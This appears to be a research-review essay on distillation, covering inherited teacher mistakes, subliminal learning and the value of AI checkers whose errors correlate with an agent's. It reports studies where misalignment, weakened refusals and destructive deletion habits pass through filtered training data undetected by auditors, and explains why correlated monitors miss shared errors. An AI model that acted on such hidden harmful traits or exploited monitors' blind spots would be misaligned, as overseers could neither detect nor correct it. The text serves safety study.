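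The student may have copied the teacher's behaviour in situations that the student creates. The student finished 65% of the problems before any training and 63% after on-policy distillation alone, which doesn't fit well with copying the teacher's overall habit, since the teacher finished 78%. Yang and colleagues gave the teacher the first 256 tokens of solutions that the on-policy student had failed to finish, and allowed it 512 more. The teacher finished 16% of them, compared with roughly 80% when the opening came from a solution the student had finished. Throughout the unfinished solutions, the teacher's probability of stopping stayed below 0.1%, so a student trained to match those probabilities learns to keep going.

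The finished and unfinished solutions belong to different problems, so difficulty could explain some of the contrast. Yang and colleagues conclude that the on-policy training removed the student's habit of finishing, but they don't identify which part of the training did it. Changing the formula, the sampling or the weight given to long answers made almost no difference. The token limit explains only a small part of the problem. When they raised it from 1,536 to 4,096, the on-policy student's unfinished answers fell from 186 to 168 out of 500, while the fine-tuned student's fell from 120 to 50.

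Fine-tuning did better partly because a filter had removed the teacher's failures before the student saw them. To find out what the filter contributed, Yang and colleagues trained students on three versions of the teacher's solutions:

| Training, with 900 problems | Finished | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with the right answer | 76% | 48% |
| Solutions with any answer | 74% | 47% |
| All solutions | 69% | 44% |
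| On-policy distillation | 63% | 40% |

Keeping every solution that reached an answer, right or wrong, worked nearly as well as keeping only those that matched an answer key. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the looser filter also left more examples to learn from, and Yang and colleagues can't rule out that correctness adds up to about three points. Still, most of the benefit came from a simple test for one visible fault, a missing answer. The server company could similarly reject any worked example that deletes a volume without first looking inside it, but it would have to suspect that fault before it could write the test.

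### Students that outperform their teachers

A student that copied every mistake could never do better than its teacher, yet students often do. The best-known evidence comes from the main experiments of Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned large models on labels written by much smaller ones. They wanted to know whether people could one day supervise models more capable than themselves, and used the small models as stand-ins for people. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

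$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that copies the teacher perfectly recovers none of the gap, and one that scores 75% recovers half.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students sometimes recovered more than 40% of the gap when they were close in size to their teachers, but near zero with the smallest teachers. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

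These students outperformed their teachers but still copied some of their mistakes, and they generally agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. When the teacher was much smaller, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to fit the teacher's particular errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same sequence in a mathematical analysis of small image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early on, but further training can undo the gain.

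Burns and colleagues also made imitation trivially easy by adding a sentence with the teacher's answer to each question. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. The student had the same knowledge as before, so its earlier success must have depended on the teacher's mistakes being hard to predict.

In these experiments the student was the more capable model, and much of the extensive knowledge it had before seeing the teacher's labels contradicted the teacher's mistakes. At the server company, the large model teaches the small one, which probably has little earlier knowledge of storage volumes to counteract errors in the large model's examples. The similarity between the models also matters. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from a weaker teacher on tasks where the two models' mistakes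 overlapped less. An agent and an advisor from the same family are likely to start with more mistakes in common.

Two studies appear to conflict on whether larger students copy more of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that widening a student from 10% to 100% of its teacher's width multiplied its extra agreement with the teacher on mistakes by more than five, and on correct answers by about 2.4. The likely reason for the difference is that the larger students in the first study brought more knowledge from earlier training. Those in the second started from scratch, so the extra width only gave them more room to fit the teacher.

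A later theoretical paper, *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026), describes an idealised network in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error by a factor of 10 cuts the student's by a factor of 100. It also gives conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all.

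Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, examine a common source of systematic mistakes. If most of the cows in a teacher's training photographs stand in pastures, the teacher may learn to identify cows by the grass. In their model, a stronger student always outperforms such a teacher, given enough labels, if cows in unusual places are equally common in the teacher's data and the student's. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference. They found the same pattern in experiments on image collections, and retraining the student on its own most confident predictions recovered some of the loss. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can make a student's training fail completely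 when the data differ in this way.

The server company has made this kind of shift, because the large model presumably learned about storage from servers where unattached volumes rarely hold backups.

### When a mistake survives training

A teacher's mistake is most likely to reach the student under these conditions:

- The mistake recurs in the training examples, in situations that the student can recognise.
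- Correct labels from another source have little weight in the training, and no filter removes the bad examples.
- The student has learned nothing earlier that contradicts the mistake.
- Training goes on long enough for the student to fit it.

The large model's habit of deleting unattached volumes meets all four conditions. A mistyped file path in one worked example fails the first, so the small model will almost certainly not learn it.

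When the large model makes a mistake consistently, the small model is more likely to copy it and the large model is less likely to catch it afterwards. Suppose the large model judges each proposal afresh, with the same accuracy it had when labelling the training data. If it labelled backups "delete" at random 20% of the time, the small model would probably learn to keep them, and if the small model proposed a deletion anyway, the large model would have an 80% chance of objecting. If the large model always labelled backups "delete", the small model would learn to delete them and the large model would approve every time.

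## What more does a student inherit when it starts from its teacher's weights?

Removing bad examples from the training data works only for mistakes that are visible in the data. A student that shares its teacher's starting weights can also pick up habits that appear in none of the examples. Researchers call this subliminal learning.

If the server company could afford a larger agent, it could share weights between agent and advisor in two ways. It could copy the large model and train the copy further. The agent would then start with the deletion habit and keep it unless later training removed it. Or the company could start from the base model from which the developer made the large model. If the base model lacked the habit, training it on the large model's examples could still pass the habit on, even if the company deleted every example that showed it.

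### The number experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described the effect in July 2025, and their study appeared in Nature in April 2026. The main experiment runs as follows:

1. The researchers give a copy of a language model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This copy is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
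3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, then ask it about its favourite animal.

In tests with GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named that same animal or tree 12% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

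Harmful behaviour spread in the same way. One teacher, after training on insecure code, became misaligned, meaning that it gave malicious answers. Its students gave harmful answers too, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. The students still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Filtering had helped Yang and colleagues' geometry student because its teacher's fault, an unfinished answer, was easy to see.

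### Was the trait visible in the data?

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed some meaningful references to the trait. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Alex Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify which ones came from a teacher with the trait. Cloud and colleagues had used AI classifiers to look for the trait, shown a model labelled examples and read many of the lists themselves, but none of these methods found it reliably.

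The better evidence comes from students in other model families. Lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed on the preference to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a recognisable reference to owls, any capable model should have been able to learn from it. The exception among different models was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved weights.

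Hickok's objection has more force for agents, because filtering can itself create a pattern in the training data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* studied agents with a destructive habit. Its filter removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's records but less than 1% of those from harmless teachers, so which tasks remained depended on where the teacher had brought up deletion. A reviewer who reads one record at a time can't see such a pattern. The study doesn't establish whether the students learned from it, and the habit also spread between larger models when the filters removed little.

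Adding an AI auditor made no clear difference. It caught all five destructive plans that the researchers had planted as a test, but it removed only one of the 1,200 records in the filtered data. Students trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 41.8% of trials, compared with 35.5% without the auditor, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

### The theorem

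Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why the shared start matters. Informally, if the teacher and student began with the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs does not move the student away from the teacher, whatever data the step uses.

A simple example is a model with only two weights, both starting at 0. It outputs a number equal to their sum, and its tendency to delete files equals the second weight. Training the teacher to delete files raises its second weight to 1, which changes its number from 0 to 1. A student that starts from the same weights is then trained only to output 1. Both weights contribute equally to the number, so training raises each to 0.5, and the student ends up with half the teacher's tendency to delete files. In a student of a different design, the number might be the first weight minus the second. Learning to output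 1 would then lower the second weight, and with it the tendency to delete files.

| Model | Number | Tendency to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 1 | 1 |
| Student with the same design and start | 1 | 0.5 |
| Student with a different design | 1 | −0.5 |

For the general case, let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. Let J(x) be the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of each weight on the output for input x, measured at θ₀. If δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about J(x)δ. One step of training with step size η, which reduces half the squared difference averaged over any dataset, changes the student's weights by

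$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\delta\right]$$

To find out how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by δ:

$$\delta^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2\right] \ge 0$$

An average of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if, to this approximation, the teacher's change has no effect on its outputs for the chosen data. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small step of ordinary training, the student's step also moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was.

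The square appears because J(x)δ is both the difference in outputs that the student is trained to remove and the change in the student's output from moving towards the teacher. For a student that started from different weights, these are two different quantities, and their product can be positive or negative. The difference in outputs then includes everything else that separates the two networks, and the change in output depends on the student's own slopes. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar square for a network with separate sets of outputs, and shows that the more outputs a student sees in one set, the more it can learn about the other.

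The theorem covers a single small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a teacher that has moved far from the shared starting weights gives a clearer signal, but that the student may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the pull lasts. The network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs. The teacher learned the digits. Students with the teacher's starting weights then learned only to match its spare outputs on images of random noise. These students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

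About 78% of the training steps moved the students in a direction that helped with digits, but only slightly. The average alignment between the students' movement and the direction that helped with digits was 0.0075, where 1 means the two coincide and 0 means they are unrelated. When Kitkana and Arora removed this small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the students matched the spare outputs just as well as before. The small but persistent component therefore accounted for the whole effect. Removing it requires knowing the trait in advance, and a developer worried about hidden habits doesn't know what the trait is.

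### What carries the trait

In language models, the student may inherit the trait as a steering vector. While a model processes text, it computes intermediate results called activations, which are long lists of numbers. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it talk about cats.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how the instruction to love cats changed a teacher's activations on average. When they replaced the instruction with this average change, the teacher's number lists still passed on the preference to students. When they kept the instruction but cancelled the change, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Training had moved the students' activations in a similar direction, and reversing that movement removed more than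 half of the preference.

This account helps predict which traits will spread. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. For four of them, including raccoons and frogs, the steering vector never changed the model's stated favourite, and none of those four preferences reached a student. The account also explains why models from other families are harder to influence. A steering vector for cats makes the teacher mention cats, which a filter can catch, but it also shifts the teacher's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. Those shifts survive the filter but have little effect on a model with different internals. However, the vector doesn't reproduce the whole effect.

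*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) agrees that teacher and student must share the internal structures that turn a preference into slightly different numbers. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times as strong in Gemma models and 1.8 times as strong in Llama models, which suggests that these structures don't have to be meaningful. But in the same paper, students imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had steered the teacher, not when they had given it written instructions. This result conflicts with Blank and colleagues' account.

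### How much of the trait gets through

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, used steering to weaken two teachers' refusal of harmful requests. The weakened teachers answered up to 1,000 harmless questions, fresh copies of the original models learned from the answers, and every model then faced 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio compares the change in the student with the change in the teacher:

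$$\tau = \frac{\text{student of steered teacher} - \text{student of normal teacher}}{\text{steered teacher} - \text{normal teacher}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that nothing got through and 1 that everything did. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer:

| Steering | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
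| None | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Llama-2 students changed little until their teacher had lost nearly all of its caution, while Qwen2.5 students became less cautious as soon as their teacher did. Some of this may be ordinary imitation, because the answers were normal prose, and a less cautious teacher may write differently even when answering harmless questions. Konig and colleagues didn't try steering the teacher in a random direction, which would show whether any disturbance weakens its students' refusals.

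The agent study had better controls, which showed that part of the effect came from the training itself. Students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks chose a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model, apparently because they had learned to act immediately. When agents could investigate before acting, these students' rate fell to 5.1%, close to the original model's 3.2%. The rate for students of the destructive teacher was still 24.9%, and 33.9% of their sessions ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model. However, students almost always obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction.

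### When transmission fails

Subliminal learning is fragile even between copies of one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A preference for cats spread best with an add-on of rank 8 (a measure of its size), one for eagles spread best at rank 64, and one for dolphins didn't spread at any rank. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

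The instructions accompanying a question also affected how often the trait appeared. One student trained under Qwen's default instructions mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when those instructions were present, but in 13% without them, close to the original model's 9%. A developer who tests an agent under different instructions from those used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

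In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later produced the effect while training all 160 million weights of Pythia-160M, a small model. The effect therefore does not require LoRA, although LoRA may make transfer easier.

Students may not inherit more complicated habits. The agent study also trained a teacher to be destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this behavior. But this teacher was trained on only half as many destructive examples, so the habit may have been too weak.

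A student can also acquire a trait related to its teacher's. To detect this, researchers train students from several teachers and measure every student on every trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) arranges such results in a matrix of teachers' traits against students' answers. Similar traits form clusters, and a student sometimes moves further towards a related trait than towards its teacher's own. For instance, an agent whose advisor tends to delete volumes might become too quick to close accounts, and a test for deleted volumes would miss this.

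### Students from a different base model

A shared start turns out to be helpful for transmission without being strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained small students on number lists from teachers that differed in the random weights they started from, the order of their original training data, or their design. They counted the runs in which a student favoured the teacher's animal more than any student of a neutral teacher did:

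| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after very long training, which also damaged the students' general command of language.

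Using a different model as the student gives less protection in on-policy distillation. The students' text contained no animals, but the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears spread in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and in a separate comparison, transfer was not consistently greater between identical models. The probabilities seem to reveal the preference, since a teacher that favours bears makes "bear" slightly more likely even in text that doesn't mention animals. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the scoring, transfer fell sharply, and it almost disappeared from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model.

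*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work showing that written text on a wide range of subjects can also carry a trait between model families. The evidence for agents is mixed. Qwen students of the destructive Llama teacher started with a destructive action 9 points more often than the original Qwen model, while the rate for Llama students rose by 34 points. Harmless training alone raised the rate by 15 points in Llama students, so the rise in Qwen students may have nothing to do with the teacher's habit. But in a smaller test with a preference for one shell command, the rate rose by 45 points in the Qwen student and only 25 in the Llama student.

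### What a review of the training data can catch

Suppose the server company discovers the large model's habit and asks it to remove every example that deletes a volume. How much this achieves depends on where the agent's weights came from:

| Agent | How the habit can reach it | Does the review help? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the advisor | It is already in the weights | No |
| Advisor's base model, trained on the advisor's examples | Visible examples and subliminal learning | Only with the visible examples |
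| Different base model, trained on the advisor's examples | Mostly visible examples | Mostly |
| Different base model, trained on the advisor's probabilities | Visible examples and the probabilities | Partly |

For the first two agents, replacing the advisor with a more independent reviewer would not solve the problem, because people and unrelated classifiers also failed to find the trait in the number lists. The company may not know which row applies to it, since two models with different names can come from the same saved weights, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o probably did.

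The advisor could examine the agent instead of the data. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* recommends testing both teacher and student in ambiguous situations, where deletion is possible but nobody has asked for it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies inherited traits from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data.

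A hidden habit does become visible once the agent proposes a deletion, but the advisor shares that habit.

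## How much is a second opinion worth when the errors are shared?

Most agents share only some of their advisor's mistakes, so the advisor's approval is usually some evidence that the agent is right. Its value depends mainly on how often both models are wrong at once. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong together 1% of the time when their mistakes are unrelated and 10% of the time when they make all the same mistakes.

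### The chance that both are wrong

Score each model 1 on a decision it gets wrong and 0 on one it gets right, and let p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>C</sub> be the error rates of the agent and the checker. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_A p_C + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_C(1-p_C)}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, and the formula is the definition of correlation rearranged. The first term is the rate when mistakes are unrelated and ρ is 0. If the models make mistakes on exactly the same decisions, ρ is 1. When the two error rates are equal, ρ equals error consistency.

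| Correlation | Both wrong, if each errs on 10% | Both wrong, if each errs on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 2.15% |
| 0.67 | 7% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% |

Halving both models' error rates cuts the cases where both are wrong to a quarter if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to about half if the correlation is 0.67. Improving the models' accuracy therefore helps less when they still tend to err on the same cases.

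Engineers have long dealt with the same problem in backup equipment. A power plant may install two pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a single flood can stop both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and in nuclear plants such failures are a main reason why backup systems don't work when needed. The usual way to estimate them, which the safety standard IEC 61508 suggests, is the beta factor. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components together, and that the rest are unrelated. For two components that each fail with probability p,

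$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2$$

Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 times and β, the share of failures from common causes, is 10%. Both pumps then fail together about once in 10,000 times. Without common causes, they would do so once in a million times, so this fairly small share makes a double failure about 100 times more likely.

The large model's tendency to delete unattached volumes is a common cause in this sense. If the agent and its advisor are each wrong 10% of the time and β is 70%, both are wrong on 7.1% of decisions, and 7 of those 7.1 percentage points come from the shared causes.

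Engineers criticise the beta factor model because its common-cause term stays the same however many backups are added. Under the model, a flood that disables two pumps also disables a third, even if the third is on higher ground. That assumption is often too pessimistic for pumps, but it is a reasonable first guess when a developer asks the same advisor to review a command three times.

### A thousand decisions

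Shared errors matter most when the two models give the same wrong answer, because a checker that compares answers will notice if they differ. The figures in this example are invented. The server company gives 1,000 decisions, each with several possible answers, to the teacher and the student:

| | Student right | Same mistake as teacher | Other mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teacher right (900)** | 828 | – | 72 |
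| **Teacher wrong (100)** | 20 | 70 | 10 |

The student is wrong 152 times. It repeats 70% of its teacher's mistakes, close to the 65% in the film-review experiment, and it makes 72 imitation slips.

The teacher now checks the student by solving each case again and flagging any answer that differs from its own. It catches 82 mistakes but misses the 70 where it gives the same wrong answer. It also flags 20 correct answers.

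Suppose the company instead uses an unrelated checker that is also wrong 10% of the time, and when it and the student are both wrong, their answers match one time in four. Of the 152 questions the student got wrong, the checker also gets about 15 wrong, and it gives the student's answer on about 4 of those. But it is also wrong on 10% of the 848 questions the student got right, causing about 85 false alarms.

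So the unrelated checker catches 66 more mistakes than the teacher, but it also raises 65 more false alarms. The extra false alarms are worth accepting if the mistakes destroy backups. However, the company must find someone to look at 233 objections instead of 102, and people who see too many warnings stop reading them.

Someone other than the checker has to settle the objections. If the agent adopts the checker's answer whenever they disagree, every final answer is the checker's, and the company ends up with 100 mistakes whichever checker it uses. The unrelated checker is better only because it objects to more of the mistakes, so a person can correct them or the agent can at least hold back.

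Now suppose the company trains the student to imitate its teacher more closely. In the middle row below, the student repeats 85 of the teacher's mistakes, makes 5 others where the teacher is wrong, and slips 36 times:

| Student | Mistakes in total | Passed by the teacher | Passed by the unrelated checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 152 | 70 | 3.8 |
| Closer copy | 126 | 85 | 3.2 |
| Perfect copy | 100 | 100 | 2.5 |

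When the teacher checks the agent, better imitation reduces the number of mistakes but increases the number that nobody notices. The teacher never objects to the perfect copy, and the company might take this as proof that the agent is reliable. With the unrelated checker, better imitation reduces both numbers. Copying the teacher closely is therefore a problem mainly for a company that also relies on the teacher to check the copy.

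These results assume that the teacher only solves each case again and always gives the same answer. A real advisor could also examine the student's evidence and reasoning, and real models vary in their answers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports an overlap of only 52.2% between the defects found in different reviews by the same AI model. A teacher that varied this much would catch some of the 70 shared mistakes and raise some new false alarms.

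The number of possible answers also matters. If the only choices are to keep or delete, two wrong answers always match, so the teacher passes 80 mistakes and the unrelated checker about 15. The least realistic assumption is that the unrelated checker is no more likely to make mistakes on the questions that the student finds hard.

### Does a follower's agreement count as evidence?

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem in which both parties are people. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) asks how someone who knows little about a subject should choose between experts who disagree. Siding with the larger group can be a mistake, because its members may all have taken their opinions from one person. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but their agreement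 gives no extra reason to believe the guru, even if there are a thousand of them.

His argument uses likelihood ratios. A piece of evidence supports a claim H to the extent that it is more probable if H is true than if H is false, and this ratio is the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds on H. If X and Y stand for two experts each believing H, their agreement is worth

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

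The first factor on the right is the value of the first expert's opinion alone, and the second is what the other expert adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether H is true or false, so the second factor is 1/1 = 1 and the follower's agreement adds nothing.

A follower who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time also contributes a factor of 1 if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. The second opinion counts only if its holder is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as a different experiment, or may examine the first expert's reasons and be prepared to reject them.

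For the server agent, H is the claim that its answer is right. Its own answer comes first and the advisor's approval second. In the invented example, the odds that the original student is right are 848 to 152, or 5.6 to 1. The teacher approves 97.6% of the student's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones, so the teacher's approval multiplies the odds by 2.1, to 11.8 to 1. The unrelated checker approves 90% of right answers and 2.5% of wrong ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by 36, to about 200 to 1. The perfect copy's approval multiplies the odds by exactly 1.

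The factor of 2.1 comes mostly from removing the student's slips. If the company had asked only the teacher, the odds would have been 9 to 1. The student's agreement raises them to 11.8 to 1 because the student follows the teacher more often when the teacher is right (92%) than when the teacher is wrong (70%). If it followed the teacher 92% of the time in both cases, its agreement would leave the odds at 9 to 1.

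Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an example of this kind of copying. Before answering a logic problem, Chad rolls a die. On a six, he gives the opposite of his classmate Beth's answer, and otherwise he copies it. Chad is fairly reliable, but nobody who already knows Beth's answer learns anything from his. Someone who knows only Chad's answer can still learn from Beth's, because his may be the opposite of hers. In the same way, a teacher's approval of a noisy student's proposal is useful because it gives the teacher's own answer, but it can't reveal a mistake in that answer.

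A real student's agreement with its teacher is somewhat better evidence than a noisy copy's. In the film-review experiment, the student agreed with the teacher on 92% of the reviews the teacher got right and 65% of those it got wrong, so its agreement multiplied the odds that the teacher was right by 1.4. An unrelated student with the same accuracy would have agreed on about 80% and 20% of those reviews, multiplying the odds by about 4.

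### The replies to Goldman

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady replies that a follower may be good at choosing whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain this with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know her record all repeat her forecast, their agreement is evidence that she is reliable, even though none of them could predict the weather. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive and considers it reasonable for a layperson to accept what most climate scientists believe, even if most of them rely on the work of a few colleagues.

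The reply hardly applies to a distilled student, because the developer chose its teacher. If the developer tested the teacher carefully first, the results are evidence that the teacher is reliable. But the developer already has that evidence, and would be counting it twice if it treated the student's agreement as further support.

Jennifer Lackey's 2013 reply distinguishes two kinds of dependence. An autonomous follower assesses the source's reliability, compares what the source says with other knowledge, and watches for reasons to doubt it. In Lackey's view, this follower's agreement adds support even if the follower's belief rests entirely on the source. A follower who only repeats the source adds nothing, but that follower is not an equally rational judge, so no special principle about dependence is needed to explain why their opinion doesn't count.

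Barnett defends Goldman's side by asking how far an outsider could have predicted the agreement. Suppose Chad always double-checks the answers he copies from Beth but never changes one. His checking adds no evidence, because anyone who knows this can predict that he will agree. If he instead corrects half of Beth's mistakes and never changes a right answer, his agreement doubles the odds that Beth is right.

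Barnett treats Coady's kind of case similarly. If Chad copies Beth only after deciding that she is reliable, we can learn from his copying that he thinks she is reliable. But someone who already knows he thinks so gains nothing from learning that he copied her.

Barnett's test is also more practical for a developer than Lackey's distinction. An advisor's approval is worth nothing if the advisor would have been just as likely to approve a bad command, even though it may write a page of reasons that looks like autonomous judgement. The server company would have to find out how often its advisor objects to mistaken deletions.

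Another of Barnett's examples shows that separate origins don't guarantee independence. In it, millions of people determine the sex of chickens by the same method, which each of them may have discovered alone. The method is 90% reliable and impossible to misapply, so when they all call one chicken male, the probability that it is male is still 90%. Likewise, agreement between two language models adds no evidence when it comes from a wrong rule that each learned separately.

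### How often do unrelated models make the same mistake?

Language models from different developers share many more mistakes than the unrelated checker in the example. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten choices per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so this agreement doesn't prove that the models have a common origin.

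Choosing a checker from another company removes only part of the overlap in errors. On HELM, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added 7 points and sharing a basic design added 8. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A developer could easily pick a closely related checker by accident.

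Studies from 2026 suggest the problem remains in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two answers. The mistakes of frontier models (the most capable ones) from different companies correlated at 0.42 on average, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a frontier model and an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. But the frontier models were more accurate, so a developer may have to choose between an accurate checker and an independent one.

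Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families held about as much information as two independent votes. The standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel of n judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs. For nine judges, a correlation of 0.39 gives 2.2 votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time. The paper blames shared errors, but weaker models outvoting the best one would also have lowered the result.

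*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest figure, an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events. This figure needs some caution because the models are older and the measure itself raises the correlation. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Forecasters who knew nothing and always gave a probability near 50% would show an even higher correlation.

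Other results point towards more independence. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on checking the work of AI agents against lists of requirements. The models' errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for programming. GPT-5.4, for example, was unusually strict about code and often treated optional conditions as requirements. Whether these overlaps are low depends on how often the models were wrong. If overlap means the shared errors as a fraction of all errors by either model, two models that erred independently would overlap by 5% if each erred on 10% of cases, and by 18% if each erred on 30%.

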